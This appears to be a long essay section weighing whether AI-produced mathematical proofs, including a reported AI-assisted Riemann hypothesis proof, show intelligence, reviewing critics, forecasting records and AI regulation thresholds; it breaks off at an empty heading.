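Some critics think that proofs are a poor measure of intelligence even within mathematics. Their case has four premises:

1. Mathematics consists mainly of creating concepts, and a proof only confirms what the concepts reveal.
2. AI answers questions that people have already formulated.
3. No training objective leads from one conceptual framework to the next.
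4. People must be able to share and understand a proof, and the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't allow this.

Klainerman argues for the first three in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He is a mathematician who works on black holes, and wrote the essay after OpenAI's October release but before the Riemann proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue for the fourth in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

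### Abel, Galois and the importance of concepts

Klainerman's best example concerns formulas for solving equations. The quadratic formula has counterparts for equations of degree three and four, but in the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula built from arithmetic and roots works for every equation of degree five.

A few years later, Évariste Galois explained why. He studied the ways of rearranging an equation's solutions that keep every algebraic relation between them true. The solutions of x² = 2, for example, are √2 and −√2. They add up to zero and multiply to −2, and both facts remain true if we swap them. These rearrangements form what mathematicians now call a group. An equation can be solved with arithmetic and roots if and only if its group can be broken down, step by step, into commutative pieces, in which order makes no difference. The group of x⁵ = 2 can be broken down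 this way, but the group of x⁵ = x + 1, which contains all 120 rearrangements of its five solutions, cannot.

Klainerman writes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's idea transformed algebra. He is probably right that Galois's idea was worth more. But nobody concludes from this that Abel lacked intelligence, and one of the most prestigious prizes in mathematics is named after him. If AI's proofs are like Abel's, they are still evidence of great ability.

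The line between proving and inventing is also less clear than the example suggests. Gowers points out that someone trying to prove that every object with property P also has property Q may look for an intermediate property R, which follows from P and implies Q. Finding a useful R means forming a concept, though a minor one. Most such concepts are never named, but a system that proves hard theorems has presumably formed some of them.

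Mathematicians haven't always rewarded concepts either. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes an unwritten rule of the profession that definitions are worth "zero points" and the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. In July, Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, perhaps the most famous prize in mathematics. He most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). Anyone who dismisses AI because it only solves problems would have to dismiss some of the most admired mathematicians too.

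### Questions that people have already asked

Klainerman says that mathematics looks like a closed system only if we reduce it to settling famous problems in established fields. That kind of work favours AI, because the questions, concepts and many of the methods already exist.

The record so far supports him. People had posed every question behind the famous results of 2026. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) divided the results known by August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques, none of which required an extensive new theory. Noam Brown of OpenAI conceded that the company's model "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

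But Galois was also working on a question others had asked, so answering old questions doesn't rule out creating new concepts. Companies also have a good reason to choose known problems. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) notes that solving an open problem is the easiest way to verify that a result is both new and interesting. If a model invented its own question and answered it, few people would be impressed.

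The shortage of AI-made questions is therefore weak evidence that models can't ask good ones. METR's finding that models designed no useful tests of AI is better evidence, because people did ask those models to come up with something worth studying.

### Can training lead to a new concept?

Developers train a model to minimize a loss function, which measures how badly the model does at some objective. Klainerman asks what the loss function would be for discovering calculus, evolution or quantum mechanics. He accepts that training can produce unexpected abilities within a fixed space of possibilities, but argues that the great changes in science came from leaving that space.

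Human evolution is a counterexample. Natural selection favoured survival and reproduction, yet humans developed calculus. An AI likewise doesn't need a loss function for calculus if its training rewards a more general ability that is enough to find it. Klainerman would probably not accept the comparison, because he doubts that human creativity reduces to algorithms and believes that the mind explores a reality beyond the physical world. His premise therefore depends as much on a disputed philosophy of mind as on how AI training works.

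There is also some experimental evidence. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, tried to get a system to rediscover a concept with a well-known history. If you take a cube's corners, subtract its edges and add its faces, you get 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. In 1758, Euler conjectured that the answer is 2 for every polyhedron. It is 0 for a picture frame, which has a hole, and mathematicians took until 1895 to prove a corrected version. They now express it with homology, which counts a surface's separate pieces (b₀), its independent loops that don't bound any part of it (b₁) and the cavities it encloses (b₂). With V corners, E edges and F faces,

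$$V - E + F = b_0 - b_1 + b_2$$

The cube has one piece, no such loops and one cavity, which gives 2. The frame has one piece, two loops and one cavity, which gives 0.

The system received tables showing how the corners, edges and triangles of various surfaces fit together, and it could use linear algebra. It posed its own conjectures, tried to prove them, and learned from the results and from a changing set of examples. It arrived at both sides of the equation and related them. The mathematician Michael Harris had separately proposed a similar challenge for AI, but Aggarwal and colleagues learned of it only while writing up their work.

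However, the tables gave a great deal away. Each has a rank, the number of its rows that are independent of one another. If the ranks are r₁ (corners and edges) and r₂ (edges and triangles), then b₀ is V − r₁, b₁ is E − r₁ − r₂, and b₂ is F − r₂. The ranks cancel:

$$(V - r_1) - (E - r_1 - r_2) + (F - r_2) = V - E + F$$

Someone who already has the tables and knows linear algebra can derive the answer in a few lines. Historically, the harder step was to represent shapes by such tables, and people supplied that representation. The experiment is evidence against the claim that optimisation can never produce a concept, but its result falls far short of what Galois did. It also used a purpose-built system, so it provides little evidence about what Claude or GPT-6 Astra could do.

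### Predictions that AI will build theories

Tsimerman expects much more of AI. *ICM 2026* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2026) reports that he ended his Fields Medal lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians by suggesting that AI would become superhuman at mathematics in the next few years, including at making conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said he felt "quite confident" that AI would very soon surpass what professional mathematicians currently do. He had just announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team.

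Klainerman calls these predictions irresponsible, partly because they demoralise young mathematicians. That may be a reason to speak carefully, but it isn't evidence that Tsimerman is wrong. Klainerman's other complaint, that the evidence doesn't justify so much certainty, is fairer, and being a great mathematician doesn't make someone a reliable forecaster of AI.

Gowers is more cautious and refuses to name anything that language models will never be able to do. He doesn't single out theory-building, but he thinks the remaining abilities will probably come "quite soon". The essay on Schneier on Security also predicts that AI will produce genuinely novel mathematics "sooner rather than later", though it says this could mean months or decades. So even some people who stress that AI hasn't built a theory don't rule out that it could.

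### Proofs that nobody can read

De Toffoli and Duede point out that for most of history, proving a theorem required understanding the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could pass these ideas on, and anyone with enough training could in principle check the proof for themselves.

In practice, mathematicians often take each other's word, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a handwritten proof. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing." He later gave up on fully understanding some famous results in his field and trusted the people who had read them. A reader can therefore verify every step of a human proof and still not understand it.

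*AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that Jordan Ellenberg said, a year before the Riemann proof, that he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof at all. Cutts calculates that reading all 17 million lines of the proof would take more than 13 working years, and that reading the later short rewrite at the same speed would take about 16 working days. But people can read a proof without understanding it, and Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that for the moment "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians have begun to work on this, and on 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

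If mathematicians come to understand the argument next year, De Toffoli and Duede could accept it as a proof, but what Alpöge and Claude did in November would not have changed. Intelligibility therefore can't measure the ability that produced the proof.

Other AI results are readable. Physics World describes an AI proof that solves a 60-year-old Erdős problem in less than a page and starts from a different point than earlier attempts. But readable results can also be uninformative. The University of Oxford's *Mathematics and AI* (2026) says that anyone can check the few lines that refute the Jacobian conjecture, but that they don't really teach us anything.

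### The value of a result and the ability behind it

Much of the criticism concerns what a result is worth rather than how much ability it took. Cohn (2026) says in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that academic mathematics is about understanding, not just getting answers. Huiberts (2026) says in *This is normal bad work* that whoever proves a theorem owes the field an explanation, including which steps are new. Both may be right. But a brilliant mathematician can fail to explain a proof, and a journal that sends the paper back isn't judging the author's intelligence.

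Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, keeps the two issues apart. He asks readers to assume that AI will soon handle a reasonable share of research tasks, and then asks what mathematicians should want. His answer is a process with five stages:

1. Someone finds a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it and accept it.
5. The result enters the textbooks, with the right proof rather than the first one.

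AI has greatly sped up finding and verifying proofs. Tao wants the profession to give less credit for being first and more for the later stages. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. He assumes from the start that AI has ability, so his position doesn't imply that AI lacks it.

Tao's own example shows that a proof's value can be a poor measure of the ability behind it. As a young man, he covered a paper by Jean Bourgain, one of the leading analysts of his time, with frustrated notes because it was so hard to follow. He later sought out Bourgain's papers. Klainerman's work is another example. He and others have proved that certain black holes are stable, in papers that run to well over 2,000 pages. He can think of no more important goal than a shorter, more conceptual proof. By his standard, the existing proof lacks something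 essential, but it obviously took great ability.

The criticism does bear on ability. Tao notes that the goals of mathematics used to go together. A person who proved a great theorem could usually explain it, teach it and see what to ask next, so the proof was good evidence of those abilities. We need separate evidence to make the same inference about AI. Tao also cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If companies train their models to solve problems and then advertise the solutions, solved problems will become a worse guide to the models' other abilities.

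A hard proof is good evidence that an AI system can find hard proofs, which is an impressive ability. It is much weaker evidence that the system can explain, teach or choose questions than it would be for a person.

### How AI and human papers differ

In *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (September 2026), Ding looked for some of those other abilities by comparing AI accounts of 11 problems, including the unit distance and Navier–Stokes problems, with 58 human papers on the same problems.

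Nobody scored the texts by hand. Ding trained programs to recognise six features, mostly by learning which words and two-word phrases distinguish one kind of paper from another. The program that measures attention to method, for example, learned from methods papers and announcements of results. Ding matched each AI text with up to five human texts of similar length on the same problem, and divided the difference in scores by the spread among the human papers. The average across the 11 problems was:

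| Feature | AI minus human, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on resolving the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connections between fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Generality | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Questions for later research | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explanation of methods | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

The AI texts settle problems and connect fields but raise fewer new questions, which seems to support the critics. However, Ding warns that the study measures how texts present research, not how anyone thinks. A model might produce more questions for later research if instructed to.

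The comparison is also uneven because most of the AI texts announce a solution, whereas most of the human papers were written while the problem was still open. A paper that only makes progress on a problem naturally contains less about resolving it and more about what remains to be done. A fairer comparison would use human papers that settled other famous problems. The connections between fields are harder to explain by this imbalance, and they fit the idea that much of AI's advantage comes from breadth of knowledge.

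### What would count, and has the bar moved?

Peter Sarnak has proposed a definite test, described in *From Solvers to Research*. He calls it the AlphaZero Test, after the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. A theorem prover would have to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without access to outside data or theory. In its original form, from 1916, the conjecture concerns the product

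$$x\,(1-x)^{24}(1-x^2)^{24}(1-x^3)^{24}\cdots = x - 24x^2 + 252x^3 - \cdots$$

Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime p, the coefficient of xᵖ in the expansion of x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴… is at most 2p^(11/2) in size. For p = 3 the limit is about 842, and the coefficient is 252. Pierre Deligne completed a proof in 1974, using a large theory that Alexander Grothendieck and others had built.

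If an AI rebuilt such a theory from scratch, Klainerman would find it hard to say that AI can't create concepts. If it found a short elementary proof instead, that would be astonishing, but he could still object. If it failed, that would show little, since the original work took many mathematicians 58 years.

People who think highly of AI often accuse critics of raising their standards, and the public debate has certainly changed. In spring 2025, AlphaEvolve made small improvements on the best known results for 23 of 67 problems, which Quanta Magazine treated as notable progress. In February 2026, Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that solutions to individual Erdős problems don't necessarily have broader implications. By August, critics were complaining that AI hadn't built a theory. In October, Gasarch (2026) joked in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that AI, unlike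 most mathematicians, merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly.

But these standards came from different people, and several of the critics have been consistent. Ellenberg rejected a huge Lean proof a year before one existed. Tao quotes William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand and think more clearly. Others changed their minds openly. Hugo Duminil-Copin said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription, but by August he said it surpassed him on some tasks. Häggström, in *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, suggested in March 2023 that a passable doctoral dissertation in mathematics would be a milestone, and in May 2026 he judged that AI had come very close.

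Raising the standard for intelligence can be reasonable, too. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, and they were right to drop that test when Deep Blue played well without it. But anyone who would have counted continued failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis as evidence of AI's limits has to count the proof as at least some evidence against them.

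It would help if critics said now what they would accept as evidence of intelligence. For example, an AI might propose a definition that mathematicians then use in dozens of papers on problems unrelated to the original one. That would come close to what Klainerman says is missing, and anyone could check it by counting the papers.

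## What forecasters expected and what happened

Forecasters have to commit to a date or a probability that anyone can check later, while critics of AI seldom say in advance what would change their minds. The forecasters' record shows how surprising the results of 2026 were and which assumptions about AI were wrong.

Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. LEAP surveys AI experts, members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, who have a record of very accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments.

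### How soon people expected the famous problems to fall

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts surveyed for LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The experts' median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and superforecasters largely agreed. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem a year after the survey.

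According to Williams, the institute's superforecasters also gave a 10% probability that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis six weeks before that deadline. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. He gave no probability for the date, so nobody can score his guess properly, but few people know both the problem and the models better than he does.

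Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a long wait too. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median answer in June 2026 was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question required AI to work independently. Mowshowitz reports that the site's projection for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Because many forecasters don't update their numbers, he thinks they really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

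Claude did even worse. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, it gave a 0.05% probability for a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its biggest mistake was a lapse of ordinary judgement, even though a model from the same family had found the proof. It did not allow for the possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed.

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, who later praised the unit distance proof, bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that by 2030, AI working on its own would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*. He offered odds of three to one, which made sense only if he thought the chance was below 25%. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026, before the *Annals* had accepted any such paper, because he expected it to happen very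 soon.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Litt | Three to one against AI writing *Annals*-level papers alone by 2030 | He conceded in August 2026 |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP's experts | 20% that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | AI alone solves a Millennium problem in about 2035 | Navier–Stokes, September 2026 |
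| 2026 | LEAP's superforecasters | 10% for another Millennium problem by the end of the year | Riemann, November 2026 |
| 2026 | Tao | An AI-assisted Riemann proof perhaps in 2050 | November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus | A Riemann proof in about 2035 | The same month |

People who looked closely at the latest results didn't predict the next ones either. In July 2026 the mathematician Trefor Bazett wrote in Asia Times that the Millennium problems seemed "as completely out of reach for AI as they do for us humans". Two months later, AI had solved one. TechSpot reports that in August, after Claude's partial result on the zeta function, James Maynard said there was "no pathway for any of these approaches to deal with the actual Riemann hypothesis". He may still be right about those approaches, since the November proof developed from a different argument. But ruling them out did little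 to help predict how soon AI would find another approach.

### How the wording affected the numbers

Some of the low probabilities reflect the prize's rules rather than doubts about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that LEAP's question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Institute said so. The Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. This process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem the institute has recognised as solved.

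Mayland therefore gave a probability of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% forecast will almost certainly prove right, because two years from September 2026 runs into 2028. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't intend to seek the prize. LEAP's experts may therefore score well on their 10% forecast even though AI solved the problem before the deadline. Their 20% for 2030 is harder to defend, since a proof published as late as 2028 could still have counted.

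Mayland was more optimistic than the median partly because of a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In January 2025, Hassabis said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. A rival company solved it about two months after that window closed, so forecasters who dismissed the remark as corporate hype would have been more accurate if they had believed it.

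### Who underestimated what

The widest comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in October. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If you had assumed that what the leaders predicted in six months would take six to 18 months, you would have been fairly accurate.

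| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Three hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
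| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most, but he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030, and he gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. The AI researchers he cites were much further off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem of that kind in about 2054.

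Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He put too much weight on the possibility that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, would return to its slower trend. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. Someone who expects scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each time will think progress is slow until the scores shoot up.

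Not all forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual best score was 40.7%. Todd's forecast of 32% was lower, even though it was for a year later. Forecasters may be better at predicting one year of progress on a known test than at predicting when AI will solve a problem that no one has solved.

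Giving a 10% or 7% chance to something that then happened also doesn't prove that the forecasters reasoned badly, because events with a probability of 10% happen one time in ten. The errors on mathematics are stronger evidence because they all went in the same direction, but they aren't independent. Anyone who underestimated the speed of progress in 2026 would have been wrong on most of these questions.

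### Where the optimists were wrong

The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. They had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. By the end of 2025, the speed-up was only about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

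AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The five are a small and unrepresentative sample, and some of the failed predictions may have been wrong only about timing, as Todd's rule for company leaders suggests. But like the models' test scores, the five results show AI doing better in mathematics than in other work.

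After the Riemann proof, some forecasters seem to have overcorrected. Mowshowitz reports that a prediction market's odds of someone settling P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. He thinks 5% had been too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

### What the errors say about the two readings

AI's success in mathematics refutes the forecasts of slow progress there. It doesn't by itself show that AI will do equally well in other fields, because someone who sees AI as a better tool could have predicted it. LEAP participants who gave high forecasts often explained them by pointing out that mathematics has a clear structure and checkable answers, which fits the view of AI as a tool.

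The reasons behind the low forecasts have fared worse. Some participants thought Millennium problems required "truly out of the box thinking" or an entirely new kind of AI system. One specialist wrote that AI could get new results from known techniques, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. Top mathematicians would not have found the Riemann proof very easy. People who considered AI a tool because of such limits have to give up that argument or, like Klainerman, argue that the limit is in building theories.

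How far the proofs should shift a forecaster's opinion depends on how likely the forecaster thought they were under each view. Someone who thought such proofs were twice as likely if AI had a new kind of intelligence than if it was a better tool should double the odds in favour of a new kind of intelligence. The odds should stay the same for a forecaster who thought the proofs were equally likely either way because the answers can be checked.

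Litt was wrong about how soon AI would do excellent mathematics, which counts against people who expected little of AI. He was also wrong that it would need broad ability to do so. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now says is "definitely not true". In his view, the models still lack many of the skills mathematicians use, but are so far ahead in other ways that they can do without them. His mistake about breadth counts against those who treat excellent mathematics as proof of general intelligence.

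The forecasts that AI would have little effect on the economy by now have been accurate, though it is too early to know how the models of 2026 will affect it. But customers paid for AI much sooner than superforecasters expected, although they may have been paying largely for help with programming.

### From hard theorems to automated AI research

Some people fear that AI will next become good at improving AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and that making better AI is one of those things. To Williams, proving the hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical work of making models more capable, though he says nobody knows whether faster progress will follow.

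This argument doesn't require AI to be a new kind of intelligence. If the results of AI research are easy enough to check, a tool could transform the field even if it is poor at other tasks, such as planning a wedding. But inferring success in AI research from success in proving theorems requires three more assumptions.

**Checking has to take little computing.** A researcher can test a new training method by training a model with it and measuring the result. That test is definite, but it takes far more computing than running a proof checker. Small models take less computing to train, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Other goals, such as making a model honest, have no agreed test.

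**The experiments need enough computing power.** If each experiment takes 100 chips for a day, a company with 10,000 research chips can run 36,500 experiments a year, enough to replace about 15 bits of good guessing. If each experiment takes all the chips for three months, the company can run only four a year, enough to replace two bits. Adding agents produces more ideas but doesn't add chips to test them. Waiting for experiments also limits how much agents can speed up a project. If thinking and programming take 60% of the project's time and experiments take the other 40%, agents that think and program ten times as fast will finish it only 2.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would finish it only 2.5 times as fast.

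**The models need judgement about what to try.** If one in 50 of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in 500 of a model's, the model needs ten times as many experiments for each success. METR found that none of the tests models designed were useful, which suggests that this is currently the weakest of the three assumptions. This may change, because a company that runs thousands of experiments can train its models on which ideas worked.

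In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That date is ambitious, given that in February Kokotajlo's median date for fully automating coding, arguably a narrower goal, was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Todd's rule of thumb would extend OpenAI's 18 months to between 18 and 54 months, which would put the automated researcher's arrival between March 2028 and March 2031.

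Whether OpenAI meets its aim will be only modest evidence for either of the two readings. The company will judge its own success, and it might count a system that carries out experiments people have designed. Its agents already finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them, so steady improvement on such tasks could look like success without any gain in judgement. Failure would also be ambiguous, because a shortage of chips could cause it. A better test would give agents and human researchers the same computing budget, let each group choose what to study, and count how many of each group's methods the company uses in its next model.

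### Outcomes that would change the odds

The table lists outcomes observable by the end of 2029. The probabilities are illustrative judgements, and readers can substitute their own. If an outcome occurs, readers can multiply the odds in favour of the intelligence reading by the outcome's likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second. If the deadline passes without the outcome, they can multiply by the figure in the last column instead.

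| Outcome | Probability on the intelligence reading | Probability on the tool reading | Multiply the odds by, if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, experts who don't know the source rate models' research proposals as highly as researchers' own | 60% | 15% | 4 | 0.5 |
| By the end of 2028, outside laboratories confirm ten biological mechanisms that agents found from a loosely worded goal | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
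| By the end of 2028, new models come close to human scores on a test of skills that its designers had kept secret | 70% | 20% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| By the end of 2029, mathematicians use a definition proposed by AI in dozens of papers on other problems | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.7 |
| By the end of 2029, the firms that use AI most report clear gains in planning, negotiating and managing | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
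| By March 2028, agents that choose their own questions match human AI researchers with the same computing budget | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| By March 2028, OpenAI announces an automated AI researcher | 50% | 40% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| By the end of 2027, AI solves another Millennium problem | 70% | 60% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| In 2027, AI-discovered drugs make up more than 1.6% of sales of recently approved US drugs | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |

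A solution to another Millennium problem, the most spectacular outcome on the list, would hardly change the odds, because more great mathematics is now likely under both readings. The drug sales figure, the median forecast of LEAP's experts, wouldn't change them at all. Drugs often take more than ten years to reach the market, so sales in 2027 will mostly reflect much older AI.

Multiplying all the ratios together would be a mistake. If a company finds a way to train models in research judgement, for instance, AI could win both the blind comparison of proposals and the contest between agents and researchers. Multiplying 4 by 2.5 would then count the same advance twice.

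## What the two readings imply for regulation

Most of the outcomes that could show which reading is right won't be clear until 2028 or later, but lawmakers are writing rules now. Many of their decisions don't depend on the answer. Some do, including whether to restrict access to powerful models.

### Resilience or restricted access

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, base a detailed policy case on the tool reading. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society but spread slowly and stayed under human control. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades however fast the underlying methods improve, because firms have to build applications and change how they work. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore do little to change their minds.

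They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They call three groups of measures "no regret" policies because these would help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting institutions such as the free press
- building up knowledge and expertise, for example through research funding and transparency rules
- direct safeguards such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers

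A fourth group includes more competition and the open release of models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these measures would make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models, because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. If everyone relies on a few models, a flaw in one exposes everyone, much as computer worms spread through Windows machines in the 2000s. Their follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, warns that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures later. According to a summary by Stephen Downes, Kapoor also objects that such measures restrict people who aren't directly responsible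 for any harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws a much darker conclusion from the Riemann proof. In a statement Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky compares it to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%, so the company's product isn't immediately deadly, but the same process might soon produce something that is.

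Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium enrichment is stronger than it sounds. In natural uranium, about seven atoms in every 1,000 are the kind a bomb needs. Reaching 15% means removing about 953 of the other 993, and going from there to 90% means removing only about 39 more. A company with 15% uranium has done most of the work. But enrichment repeats one physical process, whereas getting from proofs to better AI also takes computing for experiments and judgement about which ones to run. People who reject the comparison can accept that the proof is remarkable and still doubt that AI is most of the way to anything dangerous.

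His warning doesn't depend entirely on the intelligence reading, because even a tool might do well at AI research. Snider (2026) agrees in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that AI research may speed up soon, but thinks we are lucky that superhuman research ability arrived before a broad ability to act in the world. That order helps only if people use the time to prepare.

The two readings don't always lead to opposite policies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the view of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong", but says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct because slowing down would weaken defences while adversaries got stronger.

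In 2026, AI models that no customer could use were already finding new attacks on encryption. This undermines an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor made in April 2025. They expected risks to come mainly from the use of AI in the world rather than from its development, and thought organisations would test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. Rules that apply only once a product goes on sale would come too late for a discovery made before release.

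### What the laws measure

Whether the main laws on advanced AI cover a model depends on how general it is and how many operations, such as additions or multiplications, its training used.

| Law | Kind of model | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Displays "significant generality" and performs a wide range of distinct tasks | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | None |
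| California's SB 53 | Trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks | More than 10²⁶ operations | $500 million a year for the heaviest duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | More than 10²⁶ operations | $500 million a year |

None of these laws requires a court to decide whether a model is intelligent. Someone who thinks of Claude as a tool can agree that it performs a wide range of tasks, so a regulator can use the word "generality" without accepting the intelligence reading. But the word would probably exclude a model trained only to break encryption from all three definitions, however dangerous that model was.

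The European rule allows exceptions to its threshold. A company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. The criteria for designation include how well the model adapts to new tasks and how autonomously it works. The two readings differ on similar questions, so evidence about whether a model's abilities transfer to new tasks could affect whether the Commission designates it.

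The California, New York and Illinois laws mostly require companies to disclose information. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor put measures like these among their "no regret" policies. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues see California's SB 53 as a way for governments to gather evidence before they commit to stricter rules, which is a sensible aim while the two readings remain in dispute.

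### What a computing threshold misses

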